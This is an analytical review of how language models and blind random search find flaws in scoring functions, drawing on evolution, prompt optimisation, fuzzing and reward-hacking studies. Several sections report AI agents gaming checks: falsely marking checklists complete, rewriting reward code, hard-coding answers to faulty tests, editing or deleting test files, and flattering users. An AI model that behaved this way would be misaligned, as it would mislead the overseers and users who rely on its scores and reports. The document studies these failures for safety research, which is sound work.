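If the score had no relation to the outcome, choosing the program with the highest score would be the same as drawing one at random. The highest-scoring program of 6,000 would then have the same expected quality as the highest-scoring of ten. That would explain why the 6,000 trials were wasted, but not why brute force lost by about eight points on both sets of photographs.

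The gap must therefore have another cause. Either the language models drew from a better pool of programs, or the scorer's errors favored bad programs within the brute-force pool.

The published scores show that the pools differed. The average brute-force program scored about 48.3% on CIFAR-10 after one epoch, and the best of OlympicCoder's ten scored 47.1%. On CIFAR-100, the best program from each of the original models also scored below the brute-force average. If about half of the brute-force programs score below average, ten random draws from that pool would all do so about once in a thousand times.

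Brute force may also have been unable to produce some programs. It could use only the operations on its list, and every program it generated resized the images to 64 by 64 pixels. The fine-tuning examples included programs that resized to 256. If larger images helped the network, drawing more programs from the brute-force pool could not have found that advantage. But Shrestha and colleagues list a fixed low resolution among the study's limitations, so it is unclear whether any winning program used the larger size.

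Good evidence also suggests that the scorer favored the wrong programs. On both sets of photographs, training without augmentation beat TrivialAugment by more than eight points after one epoch but lost to it by nearly four points or more after 20. Varied images slow a network's learning at first but help it later, and a one-epoch score reflects only the slowdown. Among the brute-force programs for CIFAR-10, the average score fell from 52.6% with one operation to 44.0% with three. Selecting the highest scores probably favored programs that changed the images very little.

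This error is too consistent to be mostly luck. Shrestha and colleagues scored the same 6,000 CIFAR-10 programs with a second type of network, also after one epoch, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation would have been much lower if random variation had determined the scores. The scorer reliably measured how fast a network starts to learn, which differs from how well it performs after 20 epochs. On two of the three image sets, brute force found the programs that gained most from this structural flaw.

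The ten programs from each original model mostly showed the opposite pattern, with low early scores and good final results. People often write training code with augmentation that works well over long runs, and the models may have copied this practice. That would fit the view that a language model's preference for familiar solutions keeps it from finding some flaws. The models also wrote these programs before seeing any scores, so they had no feedback to guide them towards the flaw.

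Fine-tuning supplied that feedback. On CIFAR-100, it raised both models' one-epoch scores by about eight points but lowered their 20-epoch results, by 5.7 points for OlympicCoder and 9.1 for Qwen. Both ended up slightly below brute force. The same flawed score misled a blind search and two language models, much as the view predicts. On CIFAR-10, however, fine-tuning improved Qwen's final result by 7.4 points, even though the one-epoch score seemed equally uninformative.

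The correlations may also be misleading, because they mix programs from five proposers. On CIFAR-10, brute force had the highest average one-epoch score but the lowest average result after 20 epochs. Differences between the proposers could therefore hide a positive correlation among the brute-force programs alone. If that correlation exists, selection helped brute force, and the language models' better pool explains even more of the gap. Only ten brute-force programs per image set were retrained, all from the top of the ranking, which is too few to tell whether it exists.

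### A control that needs about 11 GPU-hours

Shrestha and colleagues describe a simple test to separate the two causes, but they didn't run it. They would randomly choose as many of the 6,000 brute-force programs as a language model's budget allows, ignoring the one-epoch scores. They would then train each chosen program for the full 20 epochs.

If the random programs do about as well as the language model's programs and better than brute force's top ten, the one-epoch selection caused the loss. If they do as badly as the top ten, the brute-force pool was worse to begin with. A result in between would mean both played a part, and would show roughly how much each contributed.

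The original models wrote only ten programs each, so the one-epoch score had no part in choosing their finalists, and ten random programs would be a fair comparison. At the study's typical training times, ten runs on each of the three image sets would take about 11 hours on one graphics processor. The retraining that Shrestha and colleagues did run took 80.7 hours.

The control would still not test how the number of candidates affects a language model. That would require one of the original models to write 6,000 programs, with only the ten that had the highest one-epoch scores going on to full training. If those ten did worse than ten of its programs chosen at random, the large number of candidates would have hurt the language model's results too. Scoring that many programs on CIFAR-10 would take about 72 hours, as it did for brute force.

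## Which flaws each kind of search can reach

Supporters of the three views may disagree partly because they have different flaws in mind. Two factors help predict which proposer will need fewer candidates to find a given flaw. The first is whether the model has been exposed to the trick in writing, either in code or in an account of an earlier exploit. The second is whether a search can reach the flaw by small steps that each raise the score. A trick that takes one short edit, or that many random candidates hit, counts as a single step.

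| Has the model met it in words? | Do small steps lead to it? | Example | Who should need fewer candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A preamble of terms that a judge model overrates | The language model, but random edits should get there too |
| Yes | No | A list type that reports a false length | The language model, by an enormous factor |
| No | Yes | A simulated body that gains energy from rounding errors | Random edits |
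| No | No | A forgotten test mode that one eight-digit number opens | Neither |

This sorting is only a prediction. Experiments in digital evolution, prompt optimization and software testing each bear on part of it.

### What random edits have found on their own

In digital evolution, random changes and selection act on simulated creatures, controllers or programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 that researchers in the field submitted. None of the 32 anecdotes involved a language model.

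Several of these cases involve errors in physics simulators. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of small cells, to move across the ground. Their simulator calculated motion in time steps and used longer steps for bodies with fewer cells because it rated them as more stable. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up with a strong force, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

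Random edits could plausibly reach this exploit gradually, because each lost cell lengthens the time step and any extra push adds speed. Evolution could also gradually reach the exploit in Karl Sims's 1994 simulations, where swimming creatures gained speed by twitching small body parts because the simulator's errors grew with faster motion. A search can find either exploit without any information about time steps.

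Another exploit appeared in 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved software to stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable, and the software controls the brake pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The scorer rewarded low stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Some candidates braked so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, so the scorer treated the landing as perfectly gentle.

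Feldt had expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. Many extreme settings probably caused the overflow, so random candidates triggered it often. The search probably could not have reached it gradually, since braking a little harder would normally increase the stress and lower the score. An engineer would start with moderate forces and might never see the overflow.

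GenProg, a genetic programming system that repairs faulty software, scores each edited program by the number of tests it passes. When one set of tests checked that a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the scorer limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

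In another experiment, the scorer compared each program's output with the correct output, which it read from text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, and without the files the scorer gave full marks to every program. A single program could therefore ruin the whole run, and selection could not distinguish it from the programs that merely benefited.

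Programmers know all of these tricks, and each may take only one short edit, so both kinds of proposer should find them. Only a count of the candidates each one tried could show which finds them sooner. Lehman and colleagues seldom give such a count, and typically write "several generations" or "almost immediately". They do report 5,000 generations for a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell two signal frequencies apart. The circuit worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory and on the chip used for the search, neither of which the scorer had varied.

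There is a better count for the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers to play it. In each iteration, the algorithm made 798 variants of the current network by adding random noise, played a game with each, and combined the best 50 into the next network.

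One evolved network completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game should have moved on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. The previous record was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. They add that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

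The exploit was hard to reach. The search scored about 800,000 networks every 1,000 iterations, and a run could last for thousands of iterations. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks with their main settings, and only one ended with an average score high enough to reflect the bug. None of the three networks saved early in training had such a score. Even the successful network apparently triggered the bug in only eight of 30 replays. Points for ordinary play could lead the search to the end of the first level, but it then had to find the right sequence of hops by chance. A language model of the time could not have learned the trick from text, because nobody had described it.

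The anecdotes are as selective as the reports of exploits by language models, so they are a poor guide to speed in general. Their publication may also have changed the comparison, because a model trained since 2018 may have read about vibrating robots, overflowing forces and deleted files. It may therefore propose some exploits that an engineer would never think of, so the plausibility prior would protect less against well-known tricks.

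### Prompts made of random tokens

Prompt optimization is a more direct test of whether a candidate has to make sense to score well. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of writing a separator, a short string between an input and the model's answer. In "This is a good movie. Answer: positive", the separator is "Answer:".

Blind search drew random tokens from the model's vocabulary. A second method had a language model write text without seeing the task. The third was OPRO, an optimizer guided by scores, and the fourth was OPRO without its written instructions. Each method submitted 160 candidates, which the scorer tested on 64 labeled examples. The table gives the accuracy of each method's highest-scoring candidate on a separate test set, in percent, averaged over seven language models and nine classification tasks.

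| Separator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Answer:" | 65.3 |
| Best of 160 random strings | 71.2 |
| Best of 160 texts written without seeing the task | 71.5 |
| OPRO | 71.4 |
| OPRO without instructions | 72.3 |

Random tokens did about as well as OPRO with the same number of candidates, probably because good separators are very common. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news item, a random string beat "Answer:" between 21% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. With so many good strings, any proposer can find one in 160 attempts, and knowledge of language adds little.

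The proposers were also weak by later standards. Each model wrote the separators for its own tests, and two of the seven models were versions of GPT-2. With the strongest model, GPT-3.5, random tokens reached 81.9% and OPRO 80.3%, but these figures come from only two random seeds. In a separate comparison on an eighth model, the better version of EvoPrompt, a form of language-model evolution, averaged 77.1% over seven tasks, against 73.7% for random tokens.

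These strings aren't exploits, because they raised accuracy on questions that weren't used to choose them, but the gains often didn't carry over to other tasks. For one GPT-2 model, the string "Alc messenger SYSTEM precipitation" raised accuracy on the 64 AG News examples from 44% to 80%. When the same model classified film reviews as positive or negative, it scored 50% with that string, which is chance level, and 81% with "Answer:".

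Lu and colleagues also tested random separators on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The best of up to 160 averaged 47.3% over four runs, compared with 38.3% for "Let's think step by step". This gain may be pure luck. The scores are consistent with a test of only 64 questions, and the team seems to have used the same questions to choose the best separators and to score them. The average random separator scored 37.8%. If 160 separators were all equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 54% by chance.

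A later paper, *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025), gives stronger support to the idea that nonsensical prompts can outscore sensible ones. Its search started from a sensible prompt with a worked example and deleted one to four random tokens at a time, keeping versions that scored well. On six classification tasks with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 77.5%. EvoPrompt reached 73.6%, and Promptbreeder, another system in which a language model rewrites prompts, reached 75.8%. The best prompts were often ungrammatical. In a pilot study with an older model, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" scored 86.7% on arithmetic problems, while the full sentence scored 81.5%.

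Feedback from the score was essential here because it guided the search towards useful deletions, which were rare. Of 1,000 pruned prompts sampled at random, very few beat a simple method that removes tokens one by one. Evolution with the same number of prompts found many more that did. As the starting prompt grew longer, random sampling's success rate fell towards zero relative to evolution's.

However, a search that accepted only improvements could get stuck, and the quality of its final prompt varied widely with the order in which it tried the deletions. Accepting slightly worse prompts, with at least 96% of the best score so far, helped it escape dead ends. A blind search that keeps some inferior candidates can therefore reach some flaws even when not every small step toward them raises the score.

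Larger models may be less sensitive to odd wording. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports average gains of only about 1% to 2% from optimizing prompts for DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and EvoPrompt's changes amounted to synonyms and light rephrasing. But *promptolution* (2025) reports gains of up to 15 percentage points on GSM8K with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, although OPRO brought no substantial gain there. Random tokens and OPRO tied on models from 2023, and that result may not hold for current ones.

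### Searching for faults on purpose

Software testers look for faults, so they can directly compare how well informed and blind search find them. Their standard blind tool is the fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and detects crashes.

*Fuzzing* (Feng, 2025) used language models to prepare inputs for a directed fuzzer, which aims at a chosen place in the code. The model writes starting inputs that reach this place, and it also writes code that alters them to suit the particular bug. On individual bugs, the method was up to 2.7 times as fast as the next-fastest fuzzer, and it exposed eight bugs within 60 seconds. These are best cases, and a full comparison would include the model's preparation time. The method also starts from a known location, while the proposer in an ordinary search loop has no such hint about where its scorer is weak.

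Models can also hinder a search. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) describes a version of AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, in which reasoning models propose the changes to each input. The results were promising, but the models sometimes broke the required format, could not natively handle binary files, and exceeded length or time limits on large inputs. More diverse responses made the fuzzing more efficient, so a model that keeps proposing similar inputs loses part of its advantage.

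*AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods under the same time limit. It tested them on 30 programs that language-model evolution had produced for five tasks, including scheduling database transactions and placing models on graphics processors. AIChilles looks for a valid workload on which the evolved program does worse than the human-written program it was meant to replace. The evolved program may crash, take much longer, use much more memory or return a worse solution.

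Each method had five six-hour runs with different random seeds. The table also gives the resources used on the model-placement task.

| Method | How it chooses the next workload | Processor hours | Language-model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fuzzing | Draws every setting at random | 5.8 | None |
| Mutational fuzzing | Alters the workload with the largest performance gap so far | 6.0 | None |
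| Property-based testing | Draws valid settings and simplifies those that cause a failure | 6.7 | None |
| Single agent | One language-model agent looks for all four kinds of weakness | 1.2 | $10.24 |
| AIChilles | A separate agent looks for each kind, guided by how often each line of code runs | 2.4 | $8.95 |

AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory, seven crashes or invalid results, and six cases of worse solutions. It found more of each kind than any other method, and it was the only one to find cases of worse solutions. On transaction scheduling it found up to 12 weaknesses in running time, while no other method found more than three on any task.

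The gap was smallest for crashes, and one example suggests why. An evolved program that balanced the load between parts of a model, called experts, assigned copies of them in batches of 20. When a workload had only eight experts, the program read past the end of its eight-entry list of candidates and crashed. Any random workload with few experts and enough copies could trigger this.

Worse solutions often depended on several settings at once. Changing one setting might make no difference, and combining two promising changes could hide the problem. In these cases, mutational fuzzing can't reach the solution through a series of small improvements. The result fits the prediction that informed search has its largest advantage where intermediate scores don't guide the search.

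But the single agent also knew what a workload means, and it did not beat blind search by much. It found none of these cases either. After finding one crash, it tended to propose slight variations of the same workload, much as language models in the numerical experiments kept proposing points close to the best one so far. On two tasks for which Zhou and colleagues compared it with the specialized agents, the single agent found only one kind of weakness and the specialized agents found three.

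### What the coverage signal contributes

AIChilles also discourages repetition by counting how often each line of the evolved program runs and favoring workloads with new patterns of counts. Fuzzers have long used a simpler version, which records only which parts of the code run. Counting worked better in this study because many weaknesses came from running the same code far too often. It also worked better than measuring how far apart the workloads' settings are.

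The way Zhou and colleagues count weaknesses may favor their method. They treat two failures as one weakness if the same function dominates the run, and they identify this function from the same line counts that guide AIChilles. A search for variety in these counts will naturally do well on a measure based on them. This can't explain why the other methods found no worse solutions at all, but it may exaggerate the differences in running time.

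None of the other four methods combined random mutation with the line counts. AIChilles differs from mutational fuzzing in both its proposer and its feedback, so its lead could come from either. To separate the two, the study would need a fifth comparison method that changes workloads at random but keeps the same archive of patterns and searches for one kind of weakness at a time. If that method matched AIChilles, the language model would have added little.

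The comparison also leaves out the language model's help before the search. AIChilles first extracts a workload's possible settings from the code, and an agent works out which combinations are valid. Zhou and colleagues gave the recovered settings to every method. Without this help, random fuzzing might have spent much of its time on impossible workloads, so the results probably understate the value of knowledge over the whole process.

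### From faults in programs to flaws in scorers

A scorer is a program and the candidate is its input, so searching for an exploit is much like fuzzing the scorer. Feldt drew this connection after his experience with the brakes, and his work helped start the field of search-based software engineering. The fuzzing results should apply best to ordinary programming errors in the scorer, such as overflows and unchecked lengths.

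They carry over less well in other respects. A crash is easy to recognize, whereas an exploit in a search loop shows up only as a high score. Most faults in a scorer will also lower a candidate's score or stop the evaluation, and the loop discards those candidates. A fuzzer could find any of these faults, but only those that raise a score can become exploits. The candidates also differ, since AIChilles adjusts a handful of settings, while a proposer in a search loop may write any program.

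The largest difference is that Feng's models and the agents in AIChilles were told to find faults, while a proposer is normally told to solve the problem. A model that can break a program when asked may still submit ordinary solutions when asked for a good schedule. Random edits don't depend on instructions, so they work the same way in both situations. Fuzzing studies are therefore more reliable evidence of which flaws an informed search can reach than of how often a proposer will reach them without being asked.

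One experiment in the AIChilles study bears more directly on scorers. The 30 evolved programs were selected for scoring well on fixed sets of workloads, so their weaknesses partly reflect what those scorers left out. Zhou and colleagues put AIChilles inside one of the evolutionary loops and gave a large penalty to any candidate in which it found a weakness. The gain over the human-written program fell from about 50% to 4% for transaction scheduling and from about 20% to zero for model placement, but the score rose for load balancing. When they only warned the proposer about the four kinds of weakness, the final program for every task still had at least one.

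The programs thus seem to have achieved much of their original gain on scheduling and placement by doing worse on things the scorer didn't measure. Some of these tradeoffs may have been reasonable, since a user might accept a slower program that finds better schedules. All the programs came from language-model loops, so the experiment can't show whether random edits would have found the same gaps in the scorer, or how many candidates they would have needed.

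## What the proposer can see and change

A language model that finds an exploit early may have known the trick before the run or learned about the scorer during it. A team has little control over what the model already knows, but it can decide what the loop shows the model and which files the model can change.

The proposer always receives a description of the task. It can also receive the scores of past candidates, written feedback such as error messages, or the scorer's own code.

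| What the proposer receives | How a language model can use it | How random edits can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | To guess what the scorer probably checks | Not at all |
| Scores of past candidates | To build on high scorers and infer what the scorer rewards | Only through the choice of parents |
| Written feedback or error logs | To see why a candidate failed | Not at all |
| The scorer's code | To look for missing checks before submitting anything | Not at all |

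Permission to change files is different, because a random edit can delete a test or a limit by accident.

### A low score and another attempt

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) compared independent attempts with repeated attempts in which the model saw its score. In the main task, a user asked the model to go through a checklist for an expensive training run and record whether every item was complete. Some items assigned to the model were incomplete. An honest answer earned a reward of −1, and a false report that everything was complete earned 1.

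In the feedback condition, the model saw its reward after each failed attempt, wrote how it could improve and tried again in the same conversation. The small model gpt-4o-mini never cheated in 10,240 independent attempts, but it cheated in 2% of 512 conversations with feedback. Without feedback, gpt-4o cheated in 0.2% of attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. With feedback, the highest rate among the larger models was 97%, although the team ran only 32 conversations for each of the two o1 models.

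A conversation contains several attempts, so comparing exploits in 2% of conversations with zero in 10,240 independent attempts exaggerates the effect of feedback. In similar runs, gpt-4o-mini had up to ten attempts per conversation, and at that length 2% of conversations is about one exploit per 500 attempts. Zero in 10,240 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 3,400. So feedback seems to have raised the exploit rate per attempt roughly sevenfold or more.

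Every honest attempt earned the same reward of −1, with no credit for partial progress. This score could not have guided a search by random edits, because selection needs some candidates to score higher than others. A language model that has seen the question can still learn from the score, since a low reward for "no" suggests trying "yes". A language model can therefore use scores to find an exploit even when no series of small improvements leads to it.

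The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the score, because the feedback condition also added an instruction to reflect. The model also had no honest way to earn a high reward, whereas most search loops reward honest candidates too. Some of the cheating was less deliberate than it sounds. In some conversations, the model tried to complete the missing items, although it had been told it was too late for that.

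In the hardest task, the model could earn a positive reward only by rewriting the code that calculated the reward. Neither gpt-4o nor gpt-4o-mini ever did so, with or without feedback.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also compared the two methods with the same budget of output tokens while collecting exploits to train gpt-4o-mini on. The table gives the number of exploits in each of three runs.

| Exploit | Output tokens | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
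|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's philosophical views | 100,000 | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating the user's bad poems | 500,000 | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |

Independent attempts produced almost four times as many exploits as feedback on the philosophical questions, where flattery is easy, but feedback produced nearly twice as many on the poems. When exploits are common, making a fresh attempt takes less compute than reflecting on a failed one, though reflection can be worth the extra compute when they are rare. The poem results are less certain because each group's model had already trained on its own exploits from the philosophical questions. The budget also excluded input tokens, and the feedback method uses more of them.

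Through training, a model can carry information from one loop into the next. After training on exploits found with feedback, gpt-4o-mini occasionally rewrote its own reward code without any feedback in two of three runs. It never did so after training on exploits from independent attempts, but two of the three runs with that training ended early because they had produced too few examples.

### Feedback in words

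Written feedback can give a model much more information than a score. It can also change the scorer, if the scorer is a language model with the conversation in its context. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, with the same model acting as both author and judge. In each round the judge gave scores from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Three human annotators per essay scored the versions with the same rubric.

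With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. A second copy of the judge was given each essay without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the conversation had inflated the first copy's scores.

The team also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them had more information than in the one-round setting. With only 23 essays per setting, the test could have missed a real gap. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and human scores rose again in later rounds.

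Giving the author more information therefore didn't always increase exploitation. Exploitation depended on whether the author and judge shared the same context, possibly because two copies of one model then misread the rubric in the same way. The loop itself created much of this flaw, which makes this different from finding a flaw that was there from the start. Teams can reduce the flaw by having a judge score each candidate without seeing the history.

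Pan and colleagues also describe a separate 2024 study, led by Alexander Pan, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement. The tweets became more toxic too, and the engagement score didn't penalize toxicity. Random edits could have the same effect if toxic tweets attract more attention, but they would first have to produce readable tweets.

Error messages from a faulty test can lead a model to an exploit. If a message shows that the test expected 3 and the program returned 2, the model can make its next program return 3, whether or not 3 is correct. *COBALT* (2026) examined this situation with deliberately faulty test results. The models could change their own code but not the tests, yet even recent models followed the wrong feedback in a considerable number of cases. A random edit doesn't use the message, so it could produce the answer the faulty test accepts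 only by chance.

Current models don't always use an available exploit right away. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier games, in an environment that offered a way to get the hidden solution. Three models, gpt-5-codex, claude-sonnet-4.6 and gemini-3.1-pro, often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they used it. Two others, qwen-3.6 and kimi-k2.5, never did. The first three may have needed those games to discover the exploit, or they may have noticed it early and used it only after losing.

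More detailed feedback can also worsen results on the intended task. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied language-model evolution to ten problems in computer-systems research. One was to run jobs on cheap cloud computers that may shut down at any time. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the proposer saw only the total cost, and by 13.0% when it also saw the five worst cases. With a full breakdown of every case, the reduction fell to 10.2%. The team attributes the drop to overfitting, in which programs fit the cases in the feedback too closely. These figures measure success at the task, so they don't show how feedback affects the number of exploits.

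### Hidden, readable and editable tests

The most direct evidence on access to the scorer comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). *ImpossibleBench* altered the tests in two collections of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. For example, a description might imply that the right answer is 2 while the test accepts only 3. The models were told to follow the description, so any program that passed must have used an exploit. Each model could submit up to ten times and was told which tests had failed.

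When the tests contained one wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks that involved fixing bugs in real software, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems. The bug-fixing agents had more tools and worked with many files, which may explain part of the difference.

On the bug-fixing tasks, the team also compared three levels of access:

- With full access, a model could read and change the tests.
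- With read-only access, it could still see the tests, but its changes to them didn't count.
- With hidden tests, it could do neither, and cheating fell almost to zero.

Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored that performance and stopped models from cheating by changing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, because the Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating that way. But a model that can read a test can still write a program that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer.

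The fall to nearly zero follows partly from the design. To pass a hidden test whose expected answer is wrong, a model has to guess that answer, and a good programmer is unlikely to do so. A model can exploit other flaws without knowing the tests. For instance, the program that kept its entire cache scored well because the scorer never checked the memory budget.

Repeated submissions with feedback mattered less than access. Averaged over all models, they raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38% on bug-fixing tasks whose tests contradicted each other, and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Both increases may come partly from having more attempts.

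Instructions mattered far more in some cases. On short problems with contradictory tests, changing the prompt's wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest wording, which told the model to stop and explain any test that was wrong, still left o3 at 33%. On the bug-fixing tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to hand the problem to a human lowered its rate from 54% to 9%. So a model that can read a faulty test can also report it, which a random edit cannot do.

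### Agents that can open the test files

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, measured how often agents cheat when they have access to the tests. Each agent worked in a folder containing a hard programming problem, a file for its solution, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. It could read and edit all of these files.

The tests matched the description on 145 of the 154 problems. The other nine were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.

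| Behavior | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered test files, clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Partial shortcut, clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |

A partial shortcut is a program that handles many cases without solving the general problem, such as one that always returns zero for large inputs. Gabor and colleagues consider it undesirable but not clearly cheating. Gemini also deleted test files in 3.4% of the clear problems, but its solutions were correct, and it was probably tidying up.

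The agents could have cheated on every problem, but they rarely cheated when an honest solution could pass. The percentages for ambiguous problems rest on only two to four cases per agent, but they fit the other experiments. Honest solutions also couldn't succeed in the checklist task and the impossible tests, and cheating was common in both. In a search loop, the pressure to cheat may therefore grow when honest improvements run out.

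Even if only one candidate in 145 hard-codes an answer, a search of 1,000 candidates will almost certainly include one that does. However, the rate in a search loop may differ from the rate in single attempts by an agent.

The 2026 version of EvilGenie added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no clear trend in cheating rates over time across developers, though rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues warn that better models can solve more of the problems honestly, so they may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

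Ordinary evaluations also show low rates of cheating. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on a search for cheating in past agent evaluations at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. On two public benchmarks, each type of successful cheating they found appeared in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of logs. On an internal test of software vulnerabilities, the figure was at least 4.8%, because agents crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Crashing a server requires no knowledge of the scorer, and a blind fuzzer might also do it.

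Looking up an answer does require understanding. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 used solutions from the internet, one in which o3 did, and none for nine other models. A NIST background page also describes a test in which the company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks. The models' performance fell by about 15%, so some of their earlier success had come from access to that site.

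A model's training can matter as much as its access. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. Both were tested under the same protocol, so the difference came from the models. The survey treats this result as suggestive because the comparison covers only one model family. It also recommends that reports of such behavior state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, because a rate means little without that information.

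### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

Some search systems let the model rewrite a whole file, while others accept only small edits to a marked section. Cheng and colleagues found that whole-file rewrites made exploits significantly more frequent and harder to spot. They describe two cases but give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In one case, programs had to assign language models to graphics processors without exceeding the available memory. A rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and carried on without a limit. In the other, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chose routes for copying data between clouds. It rewrote more of the file, and the resulting program left some of the data unsent and appeared to cut costs by 90%.

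Random edits could also exploit this freedom, since deleting one step might be enough to leave data unsent. The memory exploit is harder to find this way, because deleting the limit without handling the error would probably crash the program. A random search would have to make both changes together, which a language model can do in one edit.

A larger editable area lets both blind search and a language model reach flaws outside the original section, but it probably helps the language model more. If the area grows from 50 lines to 1,000, a random edit is only a twentieth as likely to hit any particular line, while a language model can go straight to the line that matters.

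Small edits protect only the code outside the marked section. In another of the team's problems, a program had to spread a model's experts evenly across processors. It achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The team fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. This change to the scorer works with any edit format.

### What added information does to a lead

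Reading the scorer helps most with flaws that the proposer can't find through prior knowledge or gradual improvement. One example is a forgotten test mode that opens only with a particular eight-digit number. Random edits that try one number at a time need about 100 million attempts on average, and a language model does no better unless it can read the scorer's code, in which case it may need only one.

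A simple program could also do this by copying every number in the scorer's code into its candidates. It would find the test mode quickly without understanding the code. But the search would no longer be fully blind, and it would fail if the flaw were a missing check, because the code would then contain nothing to copy.

Random edits can't use written feedback or code, so these can change only the language model's hit rate. If an error log made a model 20 times as likely to hit a flaw and the scorer's code made it 2,000 times as likely, random edits that hit the flaw once in 10,000 candidates would still hit it at that rate.

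| Information available | Model that starts level with random edits | Model that starts far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Scores and error log | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Scores, error log and code | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 |

The model that starts level with random edits gets further ahead with each addition. The other model strongly prefers ordinary solutions and starts 100 times slower than random edits. The error log narrows this gap, but the model gets ahead only once it can see the code. The view that models miss flaws because they favor plausible solutions is therefore most credible for loops that show the model little about the scorer.

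These rates are invented, and no experiment has measured them for both kinds of proposer on the same scorer. The model may also use the information to write better honest candidates, or to report the flaw if its instructions allow it.

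## Counting speed by candidate, by token and by run

A language model that needs fewer candidates than random edits to find a flaw can still cost more money. The hit rates used earlier were one in 500 for the model and one in 100,000 for random edits. If each of the model's candidates cost 1,000 times as much to produce, finding a flaw with the model would cost five times as much on average.

| | Language model | Random edits |
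|---|---|---|
| Candidates needed on average | 500 | 100,000 |
| Cost of proposing one | 1 cent | 0.001 cents |
| Total if scoring is free | $5 | $1 |
| Total if scoring one costs 1 cent | $10 | $1,001 |

If scoring is free, blind search finds the flaw for a fifth of what the model costs. One dollar buys a 63% chance of finding it with blind search and an 18% chance with the model. But blind search has to score 200 times as many candidates, so the model is cheaper once scoring costs more than about 0.004 cents per candidate. At one cent per candidate, it is cheaper by a factor of 100. In the image experiment by Shrestha and colleagues, for example, scoring 6,000 random programs took about 72 hours, so the cost of writing them hardly mattered.

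Elapsed time can give yet another ranking. If each test takes a second, a blind search of 100,000 tests takes 28 hours on one processor but 11 minutes on 150. A model that writes 500 candidates one after another, at 30 seconds each, needs about four hours however many processors are available.

### No direct race so far

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to plant a known flaw in a scorer and give blind search and a language model the same budget to find it.

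*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) comes nearest. It tested a language model on 24 models that predict patients' outcomes, each with a planted flaw, such as a reversed effect of a risk factor. The language model searched for the flaw by querying the predictive model, and found it in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the model with the smallest planted reversal. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

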